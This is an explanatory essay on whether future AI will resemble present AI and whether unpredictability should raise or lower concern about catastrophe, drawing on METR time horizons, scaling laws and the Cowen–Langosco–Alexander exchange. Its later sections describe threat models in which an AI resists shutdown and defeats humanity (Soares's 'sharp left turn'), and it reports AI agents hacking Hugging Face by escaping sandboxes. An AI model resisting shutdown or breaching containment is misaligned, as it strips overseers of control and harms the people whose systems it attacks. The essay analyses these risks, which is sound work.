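# Whether Future AI Will Resemble Present AI, and What Unpredictability Means for Risk

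## The question and the terms it needs

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depend partly on how closely the AI systems of the coming years will resemble today's. Most of today's leading systems are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text and computer code. They have improved at a fairly regular pace for several years, and some researchers expect that pace to hold. Others expect a sudden leap in ability, or a new kind of system that behaves unlike anything before it. The question matters because future systems may include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people, and some people fear that humanity could lose control of AGI or even die out.

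People also disagree about what follows if nobody can predict the future from the present. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution, that no one can foresee what so radical a technology will bring, so any particular catastrophe scenario is a remote possibility and society should go ahead with AI. Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, accepts much the same uncertainty in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023) but finds it worrying, because most surprises are bad when people build something for the first time and don't know how to control it.

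In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Cowen on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and hardly anyone would find that comforting. But ignorance about the aliens doesn't make them hostile either. Anyone who concludes from "we can't tell" that we are safe, or that we are doomed, is relying on a further belief about how such situations usually go, or about what happens if nobody intervenes.

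In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. The researchers attribute part of this disagreement to people meaning different things by AGI. The word "discontinuity" causes similar disagreement because people also use it in different senses.

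### Jumps, new kinds of system, and not knowing

"Discontinuity" can mean a jump in a measure of performance. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, uses the word this way in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Its researchers extend the past trend, measure how far a new result lies above it, and convert the gap into years of progress at the old rate. If the best chess program had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one appeared 250 points above the trend, that would be a five-year discontinuity. Chess programs did make a jump of about that size in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. The group had verified around five such jumps when it wrote, though its search was unfinished.

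Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI strong enough to make the economy grow by 50% to arrive some years before AI strong enough to make it grow by 100%. Either figure would be far outside anything in economic history. Christiano still counts this as continuous progress, because the very powerful systems come before the incredibly powerful ones.

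People also speak of a discontinuity when the kind of system changes, or its behaviour does. A recent example is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Users could already get ordinary models to write out their steps, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, date the explicit training to OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024. This was a new kind of system, but it is much less clear that it was a jump. Ge and colleagues think that gains from larger models and more data were flattening by then, and that reasoning took over and kept the overall curve rising.

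Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, gives a nuclear pile as a physical example of changed behaviour. As builders add material bit by bit, very little happens for a long time, and then the pile passes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The physicists who built the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had worked out beforehand roughly when it would start.

Unpredictability, by contrast, means that forecasters cannot say in advance what will happen, and slow change can be as unpredictable as sudden change. From the 1970s on, engineers could forecast the number of transistors on a chip fairly well by assuming it would double about every two years, but nobody could have predicted online dating or ransomware from that trend. Cowen similarly argues that people at the start of the fossil fuel era had little idea of the changes ahead, although the burning of coal spread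 over generations. Even if AI capabilities rise smoothly, people might likewise be unable to predict which jobs AI will alter, or how a more capable model will behave when nobody is checking.

People sometimes do see a jump coming. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945, Grace notes, the best one was 4,500 times as potent. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone with only a chart of past explosives would not have predicted it. But the people who built the bomb expected it to work because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and the United States spent something like $20 billion or more, in 2014 money, on the strength of that expectation. AI Impacts uses the same difference in energy to forecast a future jump in how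 densely people can store energy. The foresight about the bomb came late, though. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists did not generally think such weapons were possible a few years before their use.

The size of this jump also depends on the measure. Explosive power per kilogram rose enormously, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT replaced, excluding development costs, while a ton of TNT cost around $10,500 in 1920 (both in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough, since one price covers a whole bomb and the other only the explosive. A claim that AI progress will or won't be discontinuous likewise means little unless it specifies the measure of progress.

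### Four positions

"Concern" also needs defining, because it can mean either the probability someone assigns to catastrophic harm from AI or the priority they give to precautions against it. Langosco writes about the probability. Cowen plays down the probability, then turns to priority by arguing against slowing AI down.

Both of them take seriously a future that looks little like the present. Among those who expect more continuity, AI Impacts found no convincing argument for a large jump around AGI, and noted that some dangers arguably require one, such as a single party suddenly gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, is alarmed by continued progress itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research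 that a company would rather keep them than the best human team.

| | Less concern | More concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Future AI resembles present AI** | AI Impacts: without a large jump, a sudden seizure of decisive advantage is less likely, so planning for it matters less. | Lifland and colleagues: progress already under way leads to superhuman AI researchers within about a year. |
| **Future AI does not resemble present AI** | Cowen: nobody can foresee the outcome, so no particular catastrophe deserves much weight. | Langosco: nobody knows how to control such a system, so most surprises will make things worse. |

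The top row only roughly describes the views of those in it. AI Impacts calls the matter an open question, and its argument covers only certain dangers, not AI risk as a whole. Lifland and colleagues expect the trend to steepen as AI does more AI research, and the systems at the end of their forecast are quite unlike today's. Someone can easily believe that capability will grow smoothly and that AI systems will change in kind along the way, so when asked "will future AI resemble present AI?", the same person may answer yes about the pace of progress and no about the systems.

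### Straight lines on a logarithmic graph

Confidence in the pace of AI progress rests largely on graphs. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, who works on measuring AI progress, describes the intuition that it is remarkably regular over time. He says this intuition drives AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario.

The most famous of these lines plots the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. Then they run an AI model on the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones, so the researchers fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and look for the length at which it crosses 50%. That length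 is the model's 50% time horizon. Ge and colleagues write the curve as

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ),

where p is the chance of success, t the time that a human expert needs for the task, h the time horizon, and β a number for how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time a human expert would need, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

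*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, puts the time horizon of GPT-4, from 2023, at four minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. On a graph with one centimetre per hour on the vertical axis, GPT-4 would be less than a millimetre above zero, and earlier models would be too close to zero to see.

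A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal space to equal multiplications. The distance from one hour to two is the same as from two to four, or from four to eight. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals therefore climbs by the same distance each time, and its graph is a straight line. In symbols, if the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months

h = h₀ · 2^(t/D), and so log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/D.

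The second equation describes a straight line with slope 1/D on a logarithmic graph, which means the growth is exponential.

If a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it reaches eight hours after one year, 64 after two, and 512 after three, which is about three months of full-time work. Newsroom America reported this four-month doubling time in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that pace, one hour becomes 3.3 hours after one year and about 35 after three. Both paces give a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but after three years the horizons differ by a factor of more than fourteen.

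Trend lines can differ in height but have the same slope. Becker starts by assuming that AI is much better in some fields than in others but improves at a similar rate in all of them, which would look like a set of parallel lines. A measurement error can also shift a line without changing its slope. If METR had overestimated every human completion time by half, every horizon would be too long by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data under several assumptions and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

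A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error, usually in predicting the next piece of text, to the model's size, the amount of data, or the computation used in training. A simple version is L = a · C^(−b), where L is the error, C is the computation, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to past models. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the remaining error by about 11%. This relationship also appears as a straight line, with computation on the horizontal axis and both axes logarithmic. Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the informative inputs to forecasting. But the formula contains no dates, so a forecast for 2028 also requires knowing how much computation companies will buy by then. The formula also describes prediction error, which does not directly measure what tasks a model can do.

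### Why the start of a sigmoid looks the same

Few things double forever. Growth that begins exponentially and then runs into a limit often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs faster and faster, passes an inflection point where the acceleration stops, and levels off towards a ceiling. The usual formula is

h = K / (1 + A · 2^(−t/D)),

where K is the ceiling and A sets the starting height. Early on, the term with A is so much larger than 1 that dropping the 1 hardly matters, and what remains is (K/A) · 2^(t/D), an ordinary exponential. The ceiling has almost no effect on the curve until the curve gets near it.

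In the same example, the three curves below all start at one hour, with an initial doubling time of four months or very close to it. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and one has a ceiling of 64 hours.

| Time horizon, in hours | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 hours | 1 | 7.9 | 60 | 339 |
| Ceiling of 64 hours | 1 | 7.2 | 32 | 57 |

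After a year, a forecaster would have to distinguish 8 hours from 7.2. Real measurements are far less precise than that. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By the second year, the lowest curve is half as high as the exponential and its doubling time has grown from four months to eight, but it is only then reaching its inflection point.

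One reason METR gives for not fitting a sigmoid to its own data is that, with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. When its researchers tried fitting one to models up to March 2025, they got an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues used models up to November 2025 and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025.

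## Unpredictability as a reason for less concern

In a 2023 essay, reprinted that year by The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen writes that most Americans alive today have little feel for truly radical technological change because they have never lived through it. People who did live through it couldn't see where it was going, Cowen argues. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what the press would do. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also gave the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks people can forecast the short-term effects of such a technology, imperfectly, but not its later effects.

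Cowen uses the term "radical agnosticism" for treating every specific scenario as unlikely. Cowen argues that clever people talk themselves into something more definite because destruction is easier than creation, and also easier to describe. A story about the end of the world needs only one sequence of events that ends in disaster, while a story about how the world copes would have to explain how countless people and institutions adjust to one another, which nobody can work out beforehand. So people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from scratch, and each step they add strengthens what Cowen calls an "illusion of predictability".

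That is a good reason to distrust how convincing a story of doom feels, but it doesn't establish how much to discount the story. The examples also concern a technology's effects on a whole society over generations, and engineers can often predict narrower things. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* points out that an engineer can predict that a certain nuclear plant design might melt down, even if no one knows much about the long-term effects of nuclear power. People who fear losing control of AI think they are making a claim like the engineer's. Printing and fire also look like good bets partly because the people judging them are descended from the survivors, and no society's own past can include a technology that killed everybody.

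Cowen anticipates the objection that no one would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. Cowen replies that people cannot avoid radical uncertainty, because the long period of calm is ending whatever they decide, so they may as well gain something from the change. Cowen adds that AI could help with other existential risks, that a pause might give China the lead, and that international cooperation is not a realistic option. These claims are also forecasts, and Cowen further expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, even though Cowen argues that no one can make long-range predictions of this kind.

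Cowen still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. The disagreement is about slowing AI down and who bears the burden of proof. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, the people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case, and they are too willing to give the state more power in response to a risk that is far from certain.

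### Judging systems that nobody has built

David Hume made an older version of this complaint in the eighteenth century, when he argued that people learn what causes what only from experience, never from reasoning alone. Nobody has any experience of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, so on Hume's view nobody can say much about what one would do. The usual arguments for doom combine abstract claims about goals, intelligence and power, and an empiricist gives such arguments little weight until somebody can test each step.

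Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted part of this in its 2023 statement of its views on safety. It warned that the range of possible AI systems and failures is hard to explore by thought alone, and that even near-term systems are very hard to predict. But it took this as a reason to prepare for both easy and hard versions of the problem. An empiricist has no more experience of a harmless superintelligence than of a deadly one. Expecting to learn more later also doesn't justify a tiny risk estimate now. Someone who sees a 10% chance that future experiments will justify putting the risk at 5% should already put it at 0.5% or more.

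Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a related argument about engineering. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920. Jets became reliable through decades of refinement, which couldn't start until there was an engine to refine. LeCun expects AI to develop the same way, with mistakes that may hurt some people, as cars and planes have, but won't wipe out humanity. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he adds that almost anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, while designing a reliable one takes expertise. This is close to Cowen's point that destruction is easy to describe. TIME's editors inserted a note about the deaths that occurred before aviation became safe.

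The comparison makes sense only if today's AI is not yet the engine, and LeCun thinks it isn't. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he expects this to take a few conceptual breakthroughs that won't come from making language models bigger. A language model produces its answer piece by piece. LeCun wants a system that uses an internal model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and search for a series of them that reaches a goal. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says such systems should be controllable and safe by design, whereas developers make language models safe by fine-tuning, or further training. If he is right about all this, the good or bad behaviour of present models is rather weak evidence about how the systems people fear will behave.

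But if nobody knows the design of future AI, nobody can say that it will be safe, so LeCun's strong confidence that it will be must come from something else. Part of it comes from expecting slow progress. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes LeCun's 2024 retort that before anyone urgently works out how to control superhuman AI, somebody needs the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. LeCun told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that nothing about AI is qualitatively different from earlier technological revolutions. In Seoul in October 2026, as Park (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, LeCun said that AI develops gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and take over. By then, LeCun was describing current AI as replaying what people already know,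 except in mathematics and software.

The rest of LeCun's confidence comes from trust in engineers. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are totally preventable. They may be preventable, but OpenAI didn't prevent this one. Refinement by trial and error also depends on people surviving the errors and noticing them. LeCun's expectation that they will is a prediction about AI that may be correct, but it doesn't follow from not knowing how future AI will be designed.

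### Numbers that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, criticise the probability estimates themselves. A forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, known as a reference class, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. The forecaster can also calculate from a model, as scientists do for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate how often large ones happen, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory, so an estimate of its probability rests on the forecaster's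 own judgement, which a sceptic has no particular reason to share.

The judgements vary enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and a good record in predicting events such as geopolitical ones) spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds, though participants could earn money by persuading others.

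| Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A forecaster's track record would have to be extremely long to show whether to trust their estimates of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability of an event, and a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below 1%. The cautious forecaster therefore rates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. The two differ only on events with a true probability below ε = 0.01, which make up a share ε of all events if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On each of these events, the cautious forecaster loses, on average, something like ε points under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts. The average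 loss over all events is therefore around ε², or one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck shifts a forecaster's average over N events by about √(0.1/N), so distinguishing the two forecasters would take on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts.

That calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand questions might be enough, but that is still far more than any realistic track record would include. So a forecaster can have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be wildly wrong about extinction, and nobody could tell. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates tend to be too high, because people who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.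 This is plausible, but it is a guess, and for the reasons they give, nobody can measure the size of the effect.

They object to using these particular probabilities in policy, but not, in principle, to putting probabilities on unique events. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees with that objection in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* and thinks probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful to policymakers.

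### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it'll be fine. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise. Alexander considers three candidates and tests them on the example of an alien starship heading for Earth.

Perhaps Cowen is relying on a low base rate. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so it would take strong arguments to move anyone far from zero, and under this much uncertainty there aren't any. But there has never been a hundred-mile-long starship, so there is no base rate for one. For AI, someone could point to about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and get a rate of about 0%. Alexander answers that about a dozen times in prehistory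 a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one and wiped it out, which gives a rate of about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Each side can keep offering new comparisons, because the past cases don't determine which of them are relevant.

Alexander's dozen successions are a loose comparison, since no early human species set out to build the next. The comparison with past inventions has a different problem, which is that the estimate depends on which inventions are counted. A commenter on *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* seriously argues that AI should turn out well because nearly every technology that people have developed for economic benefit has been somewhere between fairly harmless and very good. The commenter leaves out nuclear bombs because their makers meant them to kill, which is reasonable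 but affects the estimate. Even a perfect record wouldn't bring the rate to zero. After a hundred harmless inventions, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened, gives 1 in 102, or about 1%, which is not small when the event is extinction.

Another possible premise is that extinction is only one possibility among very many. Cowen writes that all the possibilities are distant, and that extinction is merely on a par with the rest. But we can't work out the chance of extinction by counting scenarios, because they aren't equally likely and nothing fixes how finely to divide them. With the starship, the aliens might want to share their technology, study us, or buy uranium for their reactor, or they might be long dead. Someone who thought of a hundred such outcomes, only one of them fatal, could put the danger at 1%, then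 halve it by thinking of a hundred more harmless ones. They could just as well divide the fatal outcome into fifty kinds of alien weapon. Even if each scenario is unlikely, many of them may end in extinction. If there are a hundred scenarios at 1% each and thirty of them do, the chance of extinction is 30%.

The third candidate is a rule that anything nobody can prove has zero probability. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors found no studies on whether the new coronavirus could pass between people and told the public there was no evidence it could, although there was also no evidence it couldn't. When nobody can prove either side, people have to make their best guess, and Alexander's guess for AI is a 33% chance of extinction. Cowen gives no figure, and "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%.

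Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is weaker. Asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", both made-up words, Alexander would say 50%. But that figure depends on dividing the possibilities into yes and no, and somebody who divided them into three would say a third. The argument from many outcomes failed for the same reason. Alexander reached the 33% for AI by thinking about the arguments, not by applying this rule, and it's the sort of personal judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody else has reason to accept.

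The name of the fallacy is also slightly unfair to Cowen, who never quite claims that everything will be fine. He concludes that we should "take the plunge" because of the downsides of holding back as well as our ignorance. Alexander does refute the inference from "nobody can foresee this" to "the probability is low".

### Multiplying the steps

Under Langosco's post, a commenter called titotal offers a better way of getting from uncertainty to a lower number. For AI to destroy or enslave humanity, several things have to happen. People have to build highly intelligent AI systems, at least one has to rebel, it has to defeat us, and having done so it has to kill or enslave everyone. Uncertainty about the future ought to show up as uncertainty about each of these. If p is the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, then a 90% forecast of doom needs

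p⁴ = 0.9, so p ≈ 0.974.

Anyone who says 90% must be about 97% sure of every step, and titotal doesn't think the evidence comes anywhere near supporting that.

Langosco first objected that the steps aren't independent, but they don't have to be, because titotal's probabilities are conditional. Suppose someone has a 95% chance of finishing the swim in a triathlon, a 96% chance of finishing the cycling if they finish the swim, and a 99% chance of finishing the run if they get that far. Their chance of completing the race is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 90%. A fit person does better at all three, but the conditional probabilities already account for this. Langosco agreed.

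Multiplying the probabilities weakens lower estimates much less. If each of the four steps has a probability of 80%, the whole chain still comes to 41%. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10% (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). A 10% chance requires only about 56% on each step, and most people would still find it alarming.

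The result also depends on which steps go into the chain. Another commenter wondered how AI could defeat humanity without going on to kill or enslave it. If it couldn't, the last step is nearly certain once the third has happened, and any substantial doubt has to come from the first three. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster, and if there are several, their probabilities add up. Mowshowitz makes essentially this point in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, arguing that a reader can reject most of the detailed assumptions in any story of doom and still expect a bad result once humans are no longer in control.

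Still, breaking the forecast into steps showed where titotal and Langosco disagree. Langosco thought people would almost certainly lose if they built something far more capable than humanity and it turned on them. Langosco's biggest doubt was whether anyone would build it in the next 30 years or so. To titotal, building it was the most likely step, and a victory for the AI was vastly unlikely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, raises a similar objection. Marcus says that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, somebody would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being, and has never seen the pessimists do so with any sophistication. Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. The objection depends on how hard it is to exterminate a species spread over the whole planet, which people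 can investigate, rather than on the future being unpredictable.

### What a government may do with a guess

Someone can accept everything Alexander says about best guesses and still deny that a government may act on them. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases in which nobody has a sound basis for calculating the odds. One response is that people may have hunches about an unprecedented event, but they shouldn't present them as measurements or force others to make sacrifices because of them. This is the strongest reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. AI as Normal Technology argues that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, would certainly burden the people who use them, and they are entitled to a better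 reason than a forecaster's intuition.

Some people want more restraint in public discussion of AI. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, doesn't object to discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but he says in an interview, Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it does real harm when it becomes the main public discussion. LeCun makes a similar complaint to Axios about teenagers who have become depressed after reading that AI will cause human extinction. The harm may well be real, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true.

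A rule against acting on guesses also needs a default policy for when nobody can justify an estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's default is to leave AI development unrestricted, and they also say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could be confident about what raises the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

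Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, partly addresses this. It recommends policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, such as early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. But it also recommends promoting competition and the open release of models, and concedes that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Their stated reason is that they expect AI to follow the pattern of past technologies unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. This is a choice of reference class, although they don't use it to calculate a probability.

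By May 2026 the debate had shifted towards which precautions were justified. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI is abnormal because its risks emerge unexpectedly, even for the companies that build it, and that this justifies extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that people will misuse AI, and they don't rule out precaution. But they think a measure needs stronger justification the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, puts the burden on companies for harm done by others, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release is mild by this standard, unlike attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, which they think would probably fail because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Someone could accept this argument and still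 think that the probability of catastrophe is high.

Unpredictability counts against confident estimates of risk, including low ones. The superforecasters' 0.38% has no firmer basis than the experts' 3%, and LeCun's lack of worry has less support than either if the design of future systems is really unknown. As Langosco points out, uncertainty alone gives no reason to cap an estimate at 80% rather than at 1% or 0.1%. More definite beliefs could support "it will be fine", for instance that engineers will get to correct their mistakes, or that humanity is very hard to kill.

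## Unpredictability as a reason for more concern

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Langosco sorts accident scenarios into two kinds. In a default-success situation, such as modern aviation, things go right unless something specific intervenes. A plane crash usually takes several separate failures at once, such as bad weather, a communication problem and a pilot who doesn't follow the checklist. In a default-failure situation, things go wrong unless something specific intervenes. For example, when programmers write a kind of program they haven't written before, it usually crashes the first time. Fixing the bug responsible often isn't enough, because a second bug would have crashed the program anyway.

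Failure is the default when people attempt something for the first time, as with rocket test launches, and when a competent adversary is trying to break the system, as in computer security. Both conditions would apply if an AGI turned against its makers.

Ignorance is much more worrying when failure is the default. An airline passenger who knows nothing about engines has little reason to worry, because the plane's safety doesn't depend on what the passenger knows. But suppose the engineer in charge of a company's software security thinks the system is almost certainly insecure, and a colleague objects that the engineer doesn't completely understand the system and might be wrong. The objection is true but not reassuring, because someone has to understand the system well enough to find the holes before an attacker does, and that was the engineer's job.

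Langosco thinks many arguments about AI risk overlook the question of which outcome to treat as the default. One person gives a high probability of catastrophe, and another says the number should be lower because nobody can predict new technology. They may agree about how unpredictable the future is but disagree about the default. The optimist would make a better case by giving concrete reasons, such as why countries might hold off building AGI for 40 years while researchers solve alignment. Langosco adds that confident predictions of disaster can be right even when the details are wrong, as with people who were 90% sure in February 2020 that covid would be a disaster. Those people could draw on earlier epidemics, though, whereas no one has built an AGI before.

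### From 99% to 90%

Langosco sketches how someone might arrive at a 90% chance of catastrophe after allowing for their own ignorance. The numbers are illustrative, and Langosco's own estimate is not above 90%. This person imagines many ways that AGI development could go, and almost all of them end in human extinction. The exceptions seem fanciful, such as a sudden and effective treaty banning large training runs. Within this person's model, the probability of catastrophe is therefore 99%.

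The person also knows that the model is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Most technical errors seem unlikely to help, because safety researchers who are wrong about what the first AGI looks like will find it harder to control. But good surprises are possible, such as faster progress in safety research or more government action. Each is unlikely, but together they might have a 10% chance of saving the situation, which lowers the estimate to about 90%.

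It helps to write this out. If m is the probability that the model is seriously wrong, and q is the probability of catastrophe if it is, then the overall probability is

P = (1 − m) · 0.99 + m · q.

Suppose m, the probability that the model is wrong, is 95%. For the overall probability of disaster to be 90%, q, the probability of disaster if the model is wrong, must also be about 90%. If q were 50%, the overall probability would be 52%, and if q were 10%, it would be 14%. The original 99% hardly affects the result. Someone who believes that their model is almost certainly wrong needs a separate reason to expect disaster in that case, and that reason has to come from the claim that failure is the default outcome for AGI.

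Langosco doesn't argue for that claim but refers readers to others who do. Their case depends largely on the idea that the dangerous systems will differ from the ones people have tested.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that at some point a team's AI will start to perform well far outside the conditions of its training. He expects it to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, but he doesn't expect its good behaviour to extend to these new conditions. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The AI needn't rewrite its own code for this to happen, just as humans surpassed other animals without redesigning their own brains.

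Soares expects ability to carry over because many different kinds of training teach an AI how to think accurately and usefully. Failures also correct false beliefs. Someone with false beliefs about bridges, for example, will build bridges that fall down. But nothing comparable moves an AI's goals towards the ones its makers wanted, since an AI could be excellent at physics and want almost anything. An AI will usually get more of what it wants by staying switched on, so a more capable AI has a reason to discard any acceptance of being shut down that it learned in training.

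The main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left many descendants, and this gave humans hunger and a liking for sex. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting the spread of their genes as their goal.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games to pursue goals described in plain English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy, but after the left turn the AI starts trying to avoid shutdown. On this view, good test results beforehand are not much evidence either way. Soares admits that this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A better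 technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without a left turn, though he doesn't say which levels.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that nothing pulls an AI's goals towards the intended ones as strongly as reality pulls its beliefs towards the truth. Even a huge leap in ability could be harmless if good behaviour carried over along with ability, but even slow progress could be dangerous if it didn't.

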